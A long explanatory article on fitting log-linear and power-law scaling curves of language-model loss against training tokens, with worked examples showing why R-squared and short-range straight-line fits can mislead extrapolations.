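# Fitting log-linear scaling curves of language-model loss against training tokens, and what goodness-of-fit measures can and cannot show

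## Loss, tokens and learning curves

A scaling curve shows how a language model's prediction error falls as the model trains on more text. The error falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and the curve looks nearly straight when the amount of text is plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Researchers fit lines and short formulas to these curves, report a slope and a measure of how closely the formula fits the points, and then extrapolate to models far larger than any they trained. Companies use the curves to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate what later models will be like.

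### Next-token prediction and its error

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes training as a loop in which the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

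The cross-entropy loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. The probabilities of the other tokens don't enter the calculation. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 nats, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, which is the minimum. A model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has a loss of 9.21. If a model gives four consecutive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 2.30, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 1.15 nats.

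Some authors report the same quantity in bits, found by dividing nats by 0.693, so 2.30 nats is 3.32 bits. Others report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A loss of 2.30 nats gives a perplexity of about 10, equivalent on average to spreading probability evenly over ten tokens. Perplexity makes the small loss differences common in this literature easier to interpret, because a fall of 0.1 nats from any starting loss cuts perplexity by just under a tenth.

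Both measures are averages per token, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. A tokenizer that uses longer pieces produces fewer tokens, and each is harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. The same caution must apply to slopes, since they are measured in nats per token.

It also matters which text the loss is measured on. Training loss is the loss on the text the model is learning from, and a model with enough capacity can lower it by memorising. To test whether what a model has learned carries over to other text, researchers measure the loss on text withheld from training, usually called validation loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) recommend withholding two sets, a development set for the many checks made while building a model and a test set for one check, or very few, at the end. A researcher who checks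 the test set repeatedly will start to tune the model to it. If test sentences get into the training text, the loss on them will be too low. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that scaling studies use both training and validation loss. The two are usually close when a model reads each text only once, because the program computes the training loss on a passage before the model learns from it, but they diverge when text is repeated.

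### Tokens, parameters and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. Training tokens (D) are the pieces of text that the run processes. For scale, Jurafsky and Martin put one cleaned English web collection, C4, at 156 billion tokens and a later one, Dolma, at three trillion. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) puts present-day networks at between a million and a trillion parameters. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run.

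Training compute C is usually approximated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating the adjustments to the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six. A model with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Li and colleagues warn that the formula can break down for models that read very long passages at once, because the extra computation grows with the length of the passage.

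The runs on a chart of loss against tokens may differ in model size as well as in the number of training tokens. If model size is fixed, the curve will flatten once the model runs out of capacity. If the model grows along with the data, the curve will keep falling for longer, and its slope will reflect the combined effect of more data and a larger model.

### Logarithmic axes and least squares

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from one billion tokens to ten billion is as wide as the step from ten billion to a hundred billion. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), a review of learning curves across machine learning, recommends logarithmic axes because an ordinary axis can hide small but real gains. However, a logarithmic axis makes later gains look easier to achieve than they are, because each tenfold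 step takes nine times as much additional text as all the text before it.

The standard way to fit a straight line to measured losses is least squares, which chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Squaring stops misses above the line from cancelling misses below it, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total.

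| Training tokens | Measured loss | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.62 | 3.607 | +0.013 |
| 10 billion | 3.28 | 3.307 | −0.027 |
| 100 billion | 3.02 | 3.007 | +0.013 |
| 1 trillion | no run | 2.707 | |

The line falls by 0.30 nats for each tenfold increase in tokens, and the last row extends it by one more step. Many researchers also take the logarithm of the loss before fitting. This turns a power law, in which the loss is proportional to a fixed power of the token count, into a straight line. Viering and Loog point out that this changes which fit is best, because the method then minimises errors in the logarithm of the loss. Minimising errors in the loss itself requires fitting a curve to it directly.

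A straight line in the loss itself cannot hold indefinitely. The one in the table reaches zero at about 10^21 tokens and predicts an impossible negative loss beyond that. Viering and Loog call logarithmic models "suspect" for this reason whenever the measure has a bound. The objection is right, but 10^21 tokens is more than three hundred million times the size of Dolma, and a formula that is wrong in the limit can still be useful for the next factor of ten or a hundred. The practical dispute is about how far the line can be extended before it fails.

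### Learning curves before 2020

In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus counted how many repetitions it took to memorise lists of nonsense syllables, and psychologists have drawn learning curves ever since. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that the labour needed per aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of cumulative output. Novikov compares planning a large training run today to using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft.

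In machine learning, "learning curve" has several meanings. Viering and Loog reserve it for the expected error on new data as a function of the number of training examples, which means training a separate model for each amount of data. They use "training curve" for one model's error during a single run. Novikov adds the scaling law, in which error depends on model size, data and compute together. A claim that "the learning curve is a power law" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the horizontal axis measures.

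Training a multi-billion-parameter model dozens of times to find the best settings is too expensive, so developers train many small models and extrapolate from their curves. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 trained any model above two billion parameters, and most stayed below one billion. The largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many factors of ten a fitted curve can be extended and remain accurate.

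Researchers were fitting learning curves before large language models existed. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) studied programs that recognise handwritten digits, for which full training could take weeks. They assumed that test error falls towards a final value *a* as a power of the training-set size, while training error rises towards *a*, always as far below it as test error is above it. The sum of the two errors is then 2*a*, and their difference is a pure power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They measured both errors at modest sizes, estimated the final value from the sum and the rate of fall from the difference, and used these to predict the errors at larger sizes.

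For a simple classifier, Cortes and colleagues fitted the curve on 2,560 examples or fewer, and the extrapolated curve matched their measurements at several times that size. They also studied a new neural network that would need three weeks of training on the full 60,000 digits. From three measurements at smaller sizes, they predicted that its test error would be less than half that of the older network. They then trained it on the full set, and the result agreed well with the prediction. This was a proper held-out test because the fit did not use the result at 60,000, but it checked only one point, at a size not far beyond those used in the fit.

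In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001), two Microsoft researchers, measured learning curves on text. They wanted to improve a grammar checker and were deciding whether to work on better methods or gather more data. The task was to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", for which any well-edited text supplies the answers without hand labeling. They trained four quite different learning methods on growing portions of a billion-word collection, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The accuracy curves, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, appeared to them "log-linear even out to one billion words". No method was close to leveling off at a million words, the usual training size at the time.

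They meant a straight line in accuracy against the logarithm of the word count, and they judged it by eye. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so this line too has to bend somewhere. Li and colleagues and the Baidu team discussed below both later cited the same data as showing a power law in the error. The data span three factors of ten and the error falls slowly, so a chart may not be enough to tell which description is right.

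Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu applied the method to deep learning on a large scale in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used roughly fifty years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, cut it into portions that doubled in size, searched for the best model for each portion, and scored every model on one fixed validation set. In all four fields the error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between about −0.07 and −0.35. Existing theory had led them to expect −0.5 or −1.

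Language models had the smallest exponents in magnitude. For models that predict whole words, trained on 0.1 to 40 per cent of a billion-word collection, the exponent was −0.0656, and two quite different network designs gave nearly the same figure. At that rate, ten times more text lowers the loss by 14 per cent, and halving the loss would take about 39,000 times more. The translation results depended heavily on model size. With the model held fixed, the exponents were −0.36 and −0.30, and the error levelled off towards a floor. When the team took the best model for each amount of data, the exponent was about −0.13 and the straight part of the curve was longer.

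Hestness and colleagues sketched the learning curve in three parts: a flat start where the model does little better than guessing, a long power law, and a final flattening towards an error that more data cannot reduce. They did not reach the last part in any real application. Some of their largest runs had errors above the trend. They suspected the training settings, and searching for better ones usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the results supporting the power law were partly selected for their agreement with it. Viering and Loog criticize the study for fitting no rival formula, and consider the power law only a good candidate on the evidence up to 2021.

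They had some reason to be cautious, because a power law does not always fit best. In one study they review, of decision-tree classifiers on 121 datasets, at least one simple formula described the learning curve well in 86 cases. An exponential that levels off had the smallest error in 64 of those, and a power law with a floor in 13. However, these problems were small and very different from language modelling, and the study measured each formula's error only on points used in the fit.

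The Baidu group's follow-up, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), combined the fitted power laws with target error rates to estimate how much more data each task would need. The team chose the targets by consulting experts and earlier estimates of the error floor. The estimates ranged from 33 times more data for speech recognition to 971 times more for language models that predict one character at a time. Because the exponent is so small, a slight error in the exponent or the target changes the estimate greatly. From 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, and then Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, fitted curves to far larger language models, and most people now use "scaling laws" to mean their formulas.

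### What a forecaster needs from the curve

A forecaster who wants to describe a model two or three years away can estimate how much compute and text its developers will have, then use the fitted curve to predict the model's loss from those amounts. Predicting what the model can do from its loss is a further step with its own errors, and any error in the predicted loss carries over into it.

In the invented example above, the line misses no point by more than 0.03 nats, but the loss drops by 0.34 for the first tenfold increase in tokens and by 0.26 for the second. If every later drop shrinks in the same proportion, the loss follows a power law towards a floor of about 2.2 nats, and this curve passes through all three points exactly. At one trillion tokens the power law gives a loss of 2.82 and the line gives 2.71. At a hundred trillion they give 2.55 and 2.11. If repeated runs of the same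 size scattered by a few hundredths of a nat, the three measurements would not be enough to distinguish the line from the power law.

Viering and Loog suggest splitting the points on a learning curve as one splits text, fitting the formula to some points and testing it on the rest. Forecasters can do this only up to the size of the largest model already trained. Beyond that size, they have only the formula and its record so far, and must judge whether a close fit to the existing data is any reason to trust the curve outside it.

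## What the slope and R-squared of a fitted line mean

Research papers usually summarize a fitted scaling curve by its slope and R-squared. The slope is the rate at which the loss falls as training tokens increase. R-squared measures how closely the formula fits the points, with 1 as a perfect fit. Both depend on which formula the researchers fitted. If they fitted the line to the loss itself, a slope of 0.3 means that the loss falls by 0.3 nats with every tenfold increase in tokens. If they fitted it to the base-10 logarithm of the loss, the same slope means that the loss halves with every tenfold increase.

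### Three formulas for a falling loss

The log-linear form is a straight line in a plot of loss against the logarithm of training tokens. The log-log form is a straight line in a plot of the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of tokens, which is equivalent to a power law that approaches zero as tokens increase. A power law with a floor instead approaches a constant E, called the irreducible loss, and the loss above E is called the reducible loss.

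| Form | Formula | Effect of ten times more tokens | Effect of twice as many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | L = a − b log10(D) | loss falls by b nats | loss falls by 0.301b nats |
| Log-log | L = A / D^k | loss shrinks to 10^−k of its value | loss shrinks to 2^−k of its value |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + B / D^β | reducible loss shrinks to 10^−β of its value | reducible loss shrinks to 2^−β of its value |

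A log-linear slope of 0.30 nats per tenfold increase in tokens equals 0.09 nats per doubling. With natural logarithms on the horizontal axis, the same line has a slope of 0.13, because each unit then represents a 2.718-fold increase in tokens. An exponent describes a proportional change in loss, so it converts differently. The 14 per cent fall per tenfold that Hestness and colleagues found for whole-word models equals 4.4 per cent per doubling. In the floor form, an exponent of 0.366 cuts the reducible loss by 57 per cent per tenfold and 22 per cent per doubling, but does not change the floor, E.

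A log-linear fit of loss is equivalent to a power law for perplexity. If loss falls by b nats with each tenfold increase in training tokens D, perplexity is proportional to D^(−b/2.303). At b = 0.30, every tenfold increase in D lowers perplexity by 26 per cent.

Authors use "log-linear" for different kinds of fit. Banko and Brill used it in the table's sense, with accuracy in place of loss. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, a study of small language models trained on web text and on artificial sequences, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) use it for a line through the logarithm of the reducible loss against the logarithm of the number of tokens. A reader therefore has to check the vertical axis before comparing two "log-linear" slopes.

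The floor also depends on what the researchers held fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, now known as the Chinchilla law, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model of fixed size, A/N^α is a constant, so the curve against tokens flattens out at E + A/N^α. That level depends on both the text and the model, so a floor fitted at one model size does not estimate how predictable the text is.

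### Estimating the constants

Least squares has an exact solution for the log-linear form. The slope is the sum of (x − mean x)(L − mean L) over all runs, divided by the sum of (x − mean x)², where x is log10(D) for each run. The line passes through the point (mean x, mean L). The log-log form uses the same arithmetic with log L in place of L, so a spreadsheet can fit either form.

The floor form has no such solution, because β sits in an exponent. A researcher could guess β and plot the loss against D^(−β). If the guess is right, the points lie on a straight line whose height at zero is E and whose slope is B. The researcher could then try many values of β and keep the one with the smallest squared error. In practice, a general-purpose search program adjusts all the constants together. It can stop at a poor set of constants, so researchers run it from many starting points. Barkeshli and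 colleagues start each fit from 40 sets of constants and keep the best. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the full Chinchilla law from a grid of 4,500 starting points.

Both groups replaced squared error with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so one bad run pulls the curve less. Besiroglu and colleagues applied it to errors in log L and set the boundary between small and large at about 0.1% of the loss, so nearly any visible error counts as large. The choice is defensible, but their constants would differ somewhat from those of an ordinary least-squares fit to the same runs.

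Readers often cannot tell which fitting procedure a paper used. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a quantitative scaling law, and 23 did not describe how they estimated the constants. Among papers that gave the number of data points behind each law, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly below 50.

### Why a power law looks straight over a short range

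With x again standing for log10(D), the floor form becomes

L = E + B × 10^(−βx),

which is an exponential decay in x. Differentiating gives the slope of the curve on a chart with a logarithmic token axis:

dL/dx = −ln(10) × β × B / D^β.

The last factor, B/D^β, is the reducible loss, or the loss above the floor. The slope at any point is therefore a fixed multiple of the reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies both by 10^−β.

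This example uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published for the Chinchilla law, with the model size set at one billion parameters. The floor is 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174, and the curve is L = 2.174 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658. All figures from this curve, here and below, are original calculations, with no noise and no new training runs.

| Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor | Slope at that point, nats per tenfold |
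|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.238 | 1.064 | −0.896 |
| 10 billion | 2.632 | 0.458 | −0.386 |
| 100 billion | 2.371 | 0.197 | −0.166 |
| 1 trillion | 2.259 | 0.085 | −0.072 |
| 10 trillion | 2.211 | 0.037 | −0.031 |

Each slope is 43 per cent of the one above it. The curve goes from steep to almost flat as the number of tokens grows by a factor of ten thousand, so no single "slope per decade" describes it.

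Over a shorter stretch the change is much harder to see. Near any chosen point, with h the distance from it in factors of ten and s the size of the slope there, the loss is approximately

L0 − s h + ½ β ln(10) s h².

The middle term is a straight line, and the last is the first correction for curvature. The last term is ½ β ln(10) h times the size of the straight term, which is 21 per cent at half an order of magnitude when β is 0.366. A fitted line tilts and shifts to absorb part of the bend, leaving a bow whose depth is roughly β ln(10) w / 16 of the total fall, where w is the width of the data in orders of magnitude. For this curve, that is 5 per cent over one order of magnitude, 11 per cent over two and 16 per cent over three.

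Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens the loss falls by 0.26 nats, so the bow is about 0.014 nats deep. A scatter of 0.02 nats between runs would hide it. Curves with small exponents look straighter still. At β = 0.1, the bow over one factor of ten is about 1.4 per cent of the fall. A power law with a floor therefore predicts that a short stretch will look straight on a logarithmic chart, so its straightness is no evidence that the line continues.

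### What R-squared measures

R-squared compares two sets of errors. Add up the squared residuals, each being the measured loss minus the fitted loss at one point. Then add up the squared distances of the measured losses from their own average, which are the errors of a person who predicted the average loss for every run. R-squared is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

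R-squared is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that predicts no better than the average loss. It compares the fitted line with a flat line at that average. When the loss falls at every step, almost any downward line fits much better than the flat one.

The score also depends on how far the data spread along the horizontal axis. Cosma Shalizi's lecture notes for a regression course at Carnegie Mellon (2015) give the value that R-squared approaches for a straight line with slope b and random scatter of variance σ²:

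R² = b² Var(x) / (b² Var(x) + σ²).

Suppose the loss follows a line with a slope of 0.30 nats per tenfold increase in tokens, and repeated runs scatter with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Five evenly spaced runs covering a hundredfold range of tokens have a Var(x) of 0.5, and the formula gives an R-squared of 0.99. If the five runs cover only a factor of 1.6 in tokens, Var(x) is 0.005 and R-squared falls to 0.53, although the law and the scatter are the same. The wider range does give a more precise slope, with a standard error of 0.013 instead of 0.13, but it is better to report that standard error than to leave readers to guess it from R-squared. The calculation assumes that the errors of the five points are independent, which is false for checkpoints from a single training run.

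Shalizi's notes show that R-squared can come arbitrarily close to 1 even when a straight line is the wrong model. In their simulation, points scatter around a parabola that falls and then rises, yet the best straight line through them has an R-squared of 0.745.

R-squared values computed on different vertical axes are not comparable. R-squared on L measures errors in nats against the spread of the losses, while R-squared on log L measures proportional errors against the spread of the logarithms. The difference becomes large when a researcher subtracts a floor from the loss before taking logarithms. An error of 0.01 nats is 0.4 per cent of a loss of 2.371, but 5 per cent of the 0.197 above the floor at 100 billion tokens and 27 per cent of the 0.037 above it at ten trillion.

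*Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), for example, tests methods of ordering the training text. It fits the Chinchilla law to models with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters and computes R-squared on the logarithm of the loss left after subtracting the floor and the model-size term. It extrapolates to a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, where the predicted losses are 2.762 for random order and 2.738 for the best method. At that scale the predicted loss is almost entirely the floor. R-squared on the remainder does not measure error in the floor, so it offers little support for a difference of 0.024 nats.

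According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, R-squared can be used to compare formulas only when they are fitted to the same data with the same, untransformed vertical axis. R-squared then ranks the formulas exactly as their mean squared errors do, so one could report the errors instead. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), a paper on choosing which training runs to pay for, takes many of its candidate formulas from a public leaderboard that ranks them by average R-squared. On one task, two formulas with seven adjustable constants each score 0.94 and 0.73 on the same test data. A gap that large shows that the first formula fits those test points better, but it doesn't show which would fit better at token counts outside the test range.

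R-squared on test data can also be negative, and for scaling curves this can happen even when the forecast is good. In the table above, the losses at one trillion and ten trillion tokens are 2.259 and 2.211. They differ so little that a forecast 0.03 nats too high at both points, which most planners would be pleased with, has an R-squared of −0.54. Errors of the same size over the range from one billion to 100 billion tokens would give an R-squared above 0.99.

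*R-squared. Is Bigger Better?* (2024), a blog post from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, objects to finalists in a student modelling competition using R-squared to choose between fits. People fit scaling curves mainly to extrapolate, but according to the post, R-squared "does not support extrapolation beyond the domain of the data".

### Patterns in the residuals

R-squared is calculated from the sum of squared residuals, so it does not depend on their signs or order. Ten points that alternate above and below the line can give the same R-squared as five above followed by five below, although the second pattern is a clear sign of the wrong formula.

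Data sets with very different shapes can have the same fitted line and R-squared. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four examples in 1973 to counter the belief that, as Scientific American quotes him, "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". Each set in Anscombe's quartet has eleven points, and all four have the same average x and y, the same fitted line, y = 3 + 0.5x, and the same R-squared of 0.67. The first set is scattered around a line, and the second forms a smooth arch. The third lies exactly on a line except for one point far off it. In the fourth, ten points share the same x, and one distant point alone determines the slope.

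Each of these has a counterpart in scaling work. The single stray point could be a run with badly chosen training settings. The distant point could be one large run plotted beside a cluster of small ones, in which case the slope is effectively a comparison between two sizes. The arch matters most here. From left to right, its first two residuals are negative, the next seven are positive and the last two are negative. A loss curve that flattens bends the opposite way, so a straight line fitted to it leaves positive residuals at both ends and negative ones in the middle.

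A straight line can be the wrong model even when R-squared is very close to 1. *Case Study — Pontius Data*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fits a straight line to 40 calibration readings from a load cell, a device that measures force. The software prints the R-squared as 100.0 per cent, and the fit looks fine on a chart of the readings, but a chart of the residuals shows a clear curve. Adding a squared term to the formula cuts the average error from 0.00183 to 0.00016, enough to matter in calibration work.

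NIST could also test the straight line formally, because the experimenters had taken two readings at every load. Differences between readings at the same load are measurement error, which no formula could remove. They accounted for about half of one per cent of the sum of squared residuals, and the rest came from the straight line's poor fit. A scaling study could run the same test by training two or more models at each token count with different random starting values. Without repeats, a researcher has to judge the pattern of residuals by eye, and with only five or six points, noise alone will sometimes produce the same pattern of signs.

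A second NIST page, *How can I assess the sufficiency of the functional part*, treats the residual plot as the main tool for checking a formula's shape. It advises plotting the residuals against every available variable, including ones outside the formula. For a loss curve, this would mean plotting them against model size and training settings as well as tokens. The page also says that neither R-squared nor any single plot is enough to justify a formula.

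### A worked example without noise

The curve from the earlier table, L = 2.174 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658, provides a known truth for checking a straight-line fit. The log-linear and log-log forms are fitted by least squares to five exact points on this curve, evenly spaced in log D from one billion to 100 billion tokens. Both fits exclude the last two rows.

| Training tokens | True loss | Log-linear fit | Residual | Log-log fit | Residual |
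|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.238 | 3.144 | +0.094 | 3.152 | +0.086 |
| 3.16 billion | 2.872 | 2.931 | −0.059 | 2.918 | −0.045 |
| 10 billion | 2.632 | 2.718 | −0.085 | 2.701 | −0.068 |
| 31.6 billion | 2.475 | 2.505 | −0.030 | 2.500 | −0.025 |
| 100 billion | 2.371 | 2.292 | +0.080 | 2.314 | +0.057 |
| 1 trillion | 2.259 | 1.865 | +0.394 | 1.983 | +0.276 |
| 10 trillion | 2.211 | 1.439 | +0.771 | 1.700 | +0.511 |

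The log-linear fit has a slope of −0.43 nats per tenfold increase in training tokens and an R-squared of 0.944. The log-log fit has an exponent of 0.067 and an R-squared of 0.962. In both fits, the residuals are positive at the first and last points and negative at the three between them. The data contain no noise, so this pattern is entirely due to the wrong formula, though a reader who saw either R-squared in a paper would probably think the fit was good. At ten trillion tokens, both fits predict a loss below 2.174, which this one-billion-parameter model could not reach with any amount of text.

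An analyst might reasonably drop the smallest runs because the early part of a curve is unrepresentative. Using five points between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens improves the fit, but the forecast is still wrong.

| Fit | Range of the data | R-squared | Slope or exponent | Prediction at 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 1 to 100 billion | 0.944 | −0.43 per tenfold | 1.44 |
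| Log-log | 1 to 100 billion | 0.962 | 0.067 | 1.70 |
| Log-linear | 10 to 100 billion | 0.985 | −0.26 per tenfold | 1.84 |
| Log-log | 10 to 100 billion | 0.988 | 0.045 | 1.92 |
| True curve | | | 0.366 | 2.21 |

The narrower log-linear fit has residuals of +0.014, −0.008, −0.014, −0.006 and +0.013, which are small enough to be mistaken for noise in a real experiment. But the line crosses the floor at about 510 billion tokens, only five times the token count of its last point. At ten trillion tokens it is 0.37 nats too low, so it predicts a perplexity of 6.3 when the true value is 9.1. The error grows as soon as the line is extended past the fitted range, because the line's slope is the average over that range and the curve has already flattened to a slope of −0.17 by the end of it.

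Adding a constant to every loss, or multiplying every loss by a constant, changes a fitted line but not its R-squared. In a power law with a floor, the floor is an added constant, and moving the points along the log-token axis only multiplies the reducible loss by a constant. So for noise-free points from such a curve, the R-squared of a log-linear fit depends only on β, the spacing of the points and the width of their range on that axis. Five points between 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, where the curve is steep, give an R-squared of 0.985 and a slope of −0.60. Five points between 1 trillion and 10 trillion tokens, where the loss has almost stopped falling, also give 0.985, with a slope of −0.05. It is therefore impossible to tell from R-squared how close the loss is to its floor.

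### Leaving out the floor

The log-log exponents in the example, 0.067 and 0.045, are a fifth and an eighth of the true value. The size of this error follows from the formula. On log-log axes the slope of a curve is the proportional change in loss per proportional change in tokens, and for a power law with a floor that works out as

apparent exponent = β × (L − E) / L.

The apparent exponent is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. At one billion tokens the share is a third, so the apparent exponent is 0.120. At 100 billion tokens the share is a twelfth, so the apparent exponent is 0.030. A log-log fit without a floor gives an exponent between these values, depending on the token counts of the runs.

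Barkeshli and colleagues found the same bias in published work. They write that omitting the irreducible loss can easily understate exponents by more than a factor of two. Their example concerns model size rather than tokens. They took six models from Pythia, a family of open language models trained on 300 billion tokens each, and fitted loss against the number of parameters with and without an irreducible loss. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. They expect the same problem in an exponent of 0.07 that Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. Six points are few for fitting three constants, so the size of the bias is uncertain, but its direction follows from algebra whenever there is an irreducible loss.

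If the floor is real, a straight line on log-log axes is the wrong thing to look for, and Barkeshli and colleagues say that the points should curve. A common remedy is to subtract the floor first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that the logarithm of L − E is then a straight line in the logarithm of the tokens, with −β as its slope. Zhao also warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent. The five points from 1 to 100 billion tokens show how much:

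| Floor subtracted before the log-log fit | Fitted exponent | R-squared on the new axis |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.067 | 0.962 |
| 2.00 | 0.262 | 0.995 |
| 2.174 (true) | 0.366 | 1.000 |
| 2.30 | 0.550 | 0.985 |

Setting the floor 0.17 nats too low gives an R-squared of 0.995 but an exponent more than 25% too small. Setting it 0.13 nats too high gives an exponent 50% too large, and R-squared is still 0.985. An error in the floor matters most at the largest token counts, where little loss remains above it. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their estimate of the floor, E. In the example, the reducible loss at ten trillion tokens is 0.037, so an error of that size would either nearly double it or remove most of it.

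Barkeshli and colleagues compared their floor formula with an exponential decay with a floor. On curves of loss against tokens, their formula's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. However, an exponential in the token count gets close to its floor within a few multiples of its starting scale, so it is an easy alternative to beat on data that span several factors of ten. The comparison rules out very fast flattening, but it doesn't show whether the loss flattens at the rate that the fitted exponent implies.

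They also report that the fitted constants were sensitive to the range of data in nearly every case, including their refit of the Chinchilla runs, and that their confidence intervals do not include this source of error. If the formula were exact and the noise small, every range would give the same E, B and β. If the constants shift with the range, either the noise is large compared with the bend in the curve or the formula holds only locally. A forecaster can measure the effect with little compute by refitting the curve without the smallest runs, then without the largest, and comparing the predictions at the target size.

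## Sweeps of separately trained models

In a scaling sweep, researchers train many models with the same recipe, change only the model size and the number of training tokens, and record each model's final loss. The recipe consists of the network design, the mix of text, the tokenizer and the training settings. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each step.

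A sweep trains a separate model for each token count, with a learning-rate schedule planned for that count. Training one model for a long time and recording its loss along the way would take less compute, but those losses would be too high. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as a result. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of a planned 100 billion has not yet had that drop. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that planning the decline for a run more than 25 per cent longer than the real one clearly raises the loss.

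Separate runs also have independent errors, which the usual standard error of a slope assumes. But a sweep has few points and small models. The largest model in the Hoffmann sweep had 16 billion parameters, at a time when the largest conventional language models had over 500 billion. All the runs share one recipe and usually one mix of text, so the scatter around the fitted curve cannot be used to estimate how much the curve would shift under another recipe.

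If every model in a sweep is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, model size and training tokens increase together, and no fit can separate their effects well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits formulas to sweeps of this kind and tests them on runs with other ratios. On those runs, the mean R-squared is 0.78 for the Chinchilla law and 0.50 for an older formula from OpenAI.

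### Power laws without a floor

The older formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which set the pattern for later sweeps. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages linked on Reddit, and varied the amount of text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, enough to go through the full collection nearly six times. Their D counts distinct tokens, not tokens processed. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one design, of about 700 million parameters, on subsets of the collection and stopped each run when the loss on withheld text stopped falling.

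The losses lay close to straight lines on log-log axes, and the team fitted power laws with no floor.

| What grows | Loss is proportional to | Effect of ten times more | Range of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | N^−0.076 | 16 per cent lower | six factors of ten |
| Distinct tokens, D | D^−0.095 | 20 per cent lower | over two factors of ten |
| Compute, C | C^−0.050 | 11 per cent lower | eight factors of ten |

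The compute exponent includes a correction for batch size. Without it, the exponent was 0.057. Each law applies only when the other quantities are not holding the model back. To cover both limits at once, the team used

L = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D,

where N_c and D_c are fitted constants and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and tokens. In this formula, the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model.

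Kaplan and colleagues also tried a log-linear fit of loss against the number of parameters, and reported that a power law was "qualitatively much more accurate." Over a 100,000-fold range of model sizes, a log-linear fit to their power law would miss by up to about 0.18 nats, which is easy to see on a chart. The evidence on tokens is weaker. Over the top hundredfold of their data range, a log-linear fit would miss by only about 0.03 nats. They put the variation between repeated runs at 0.02 nats in one place and 0.05 in another, so the two forms are hard to tell apart over that range.

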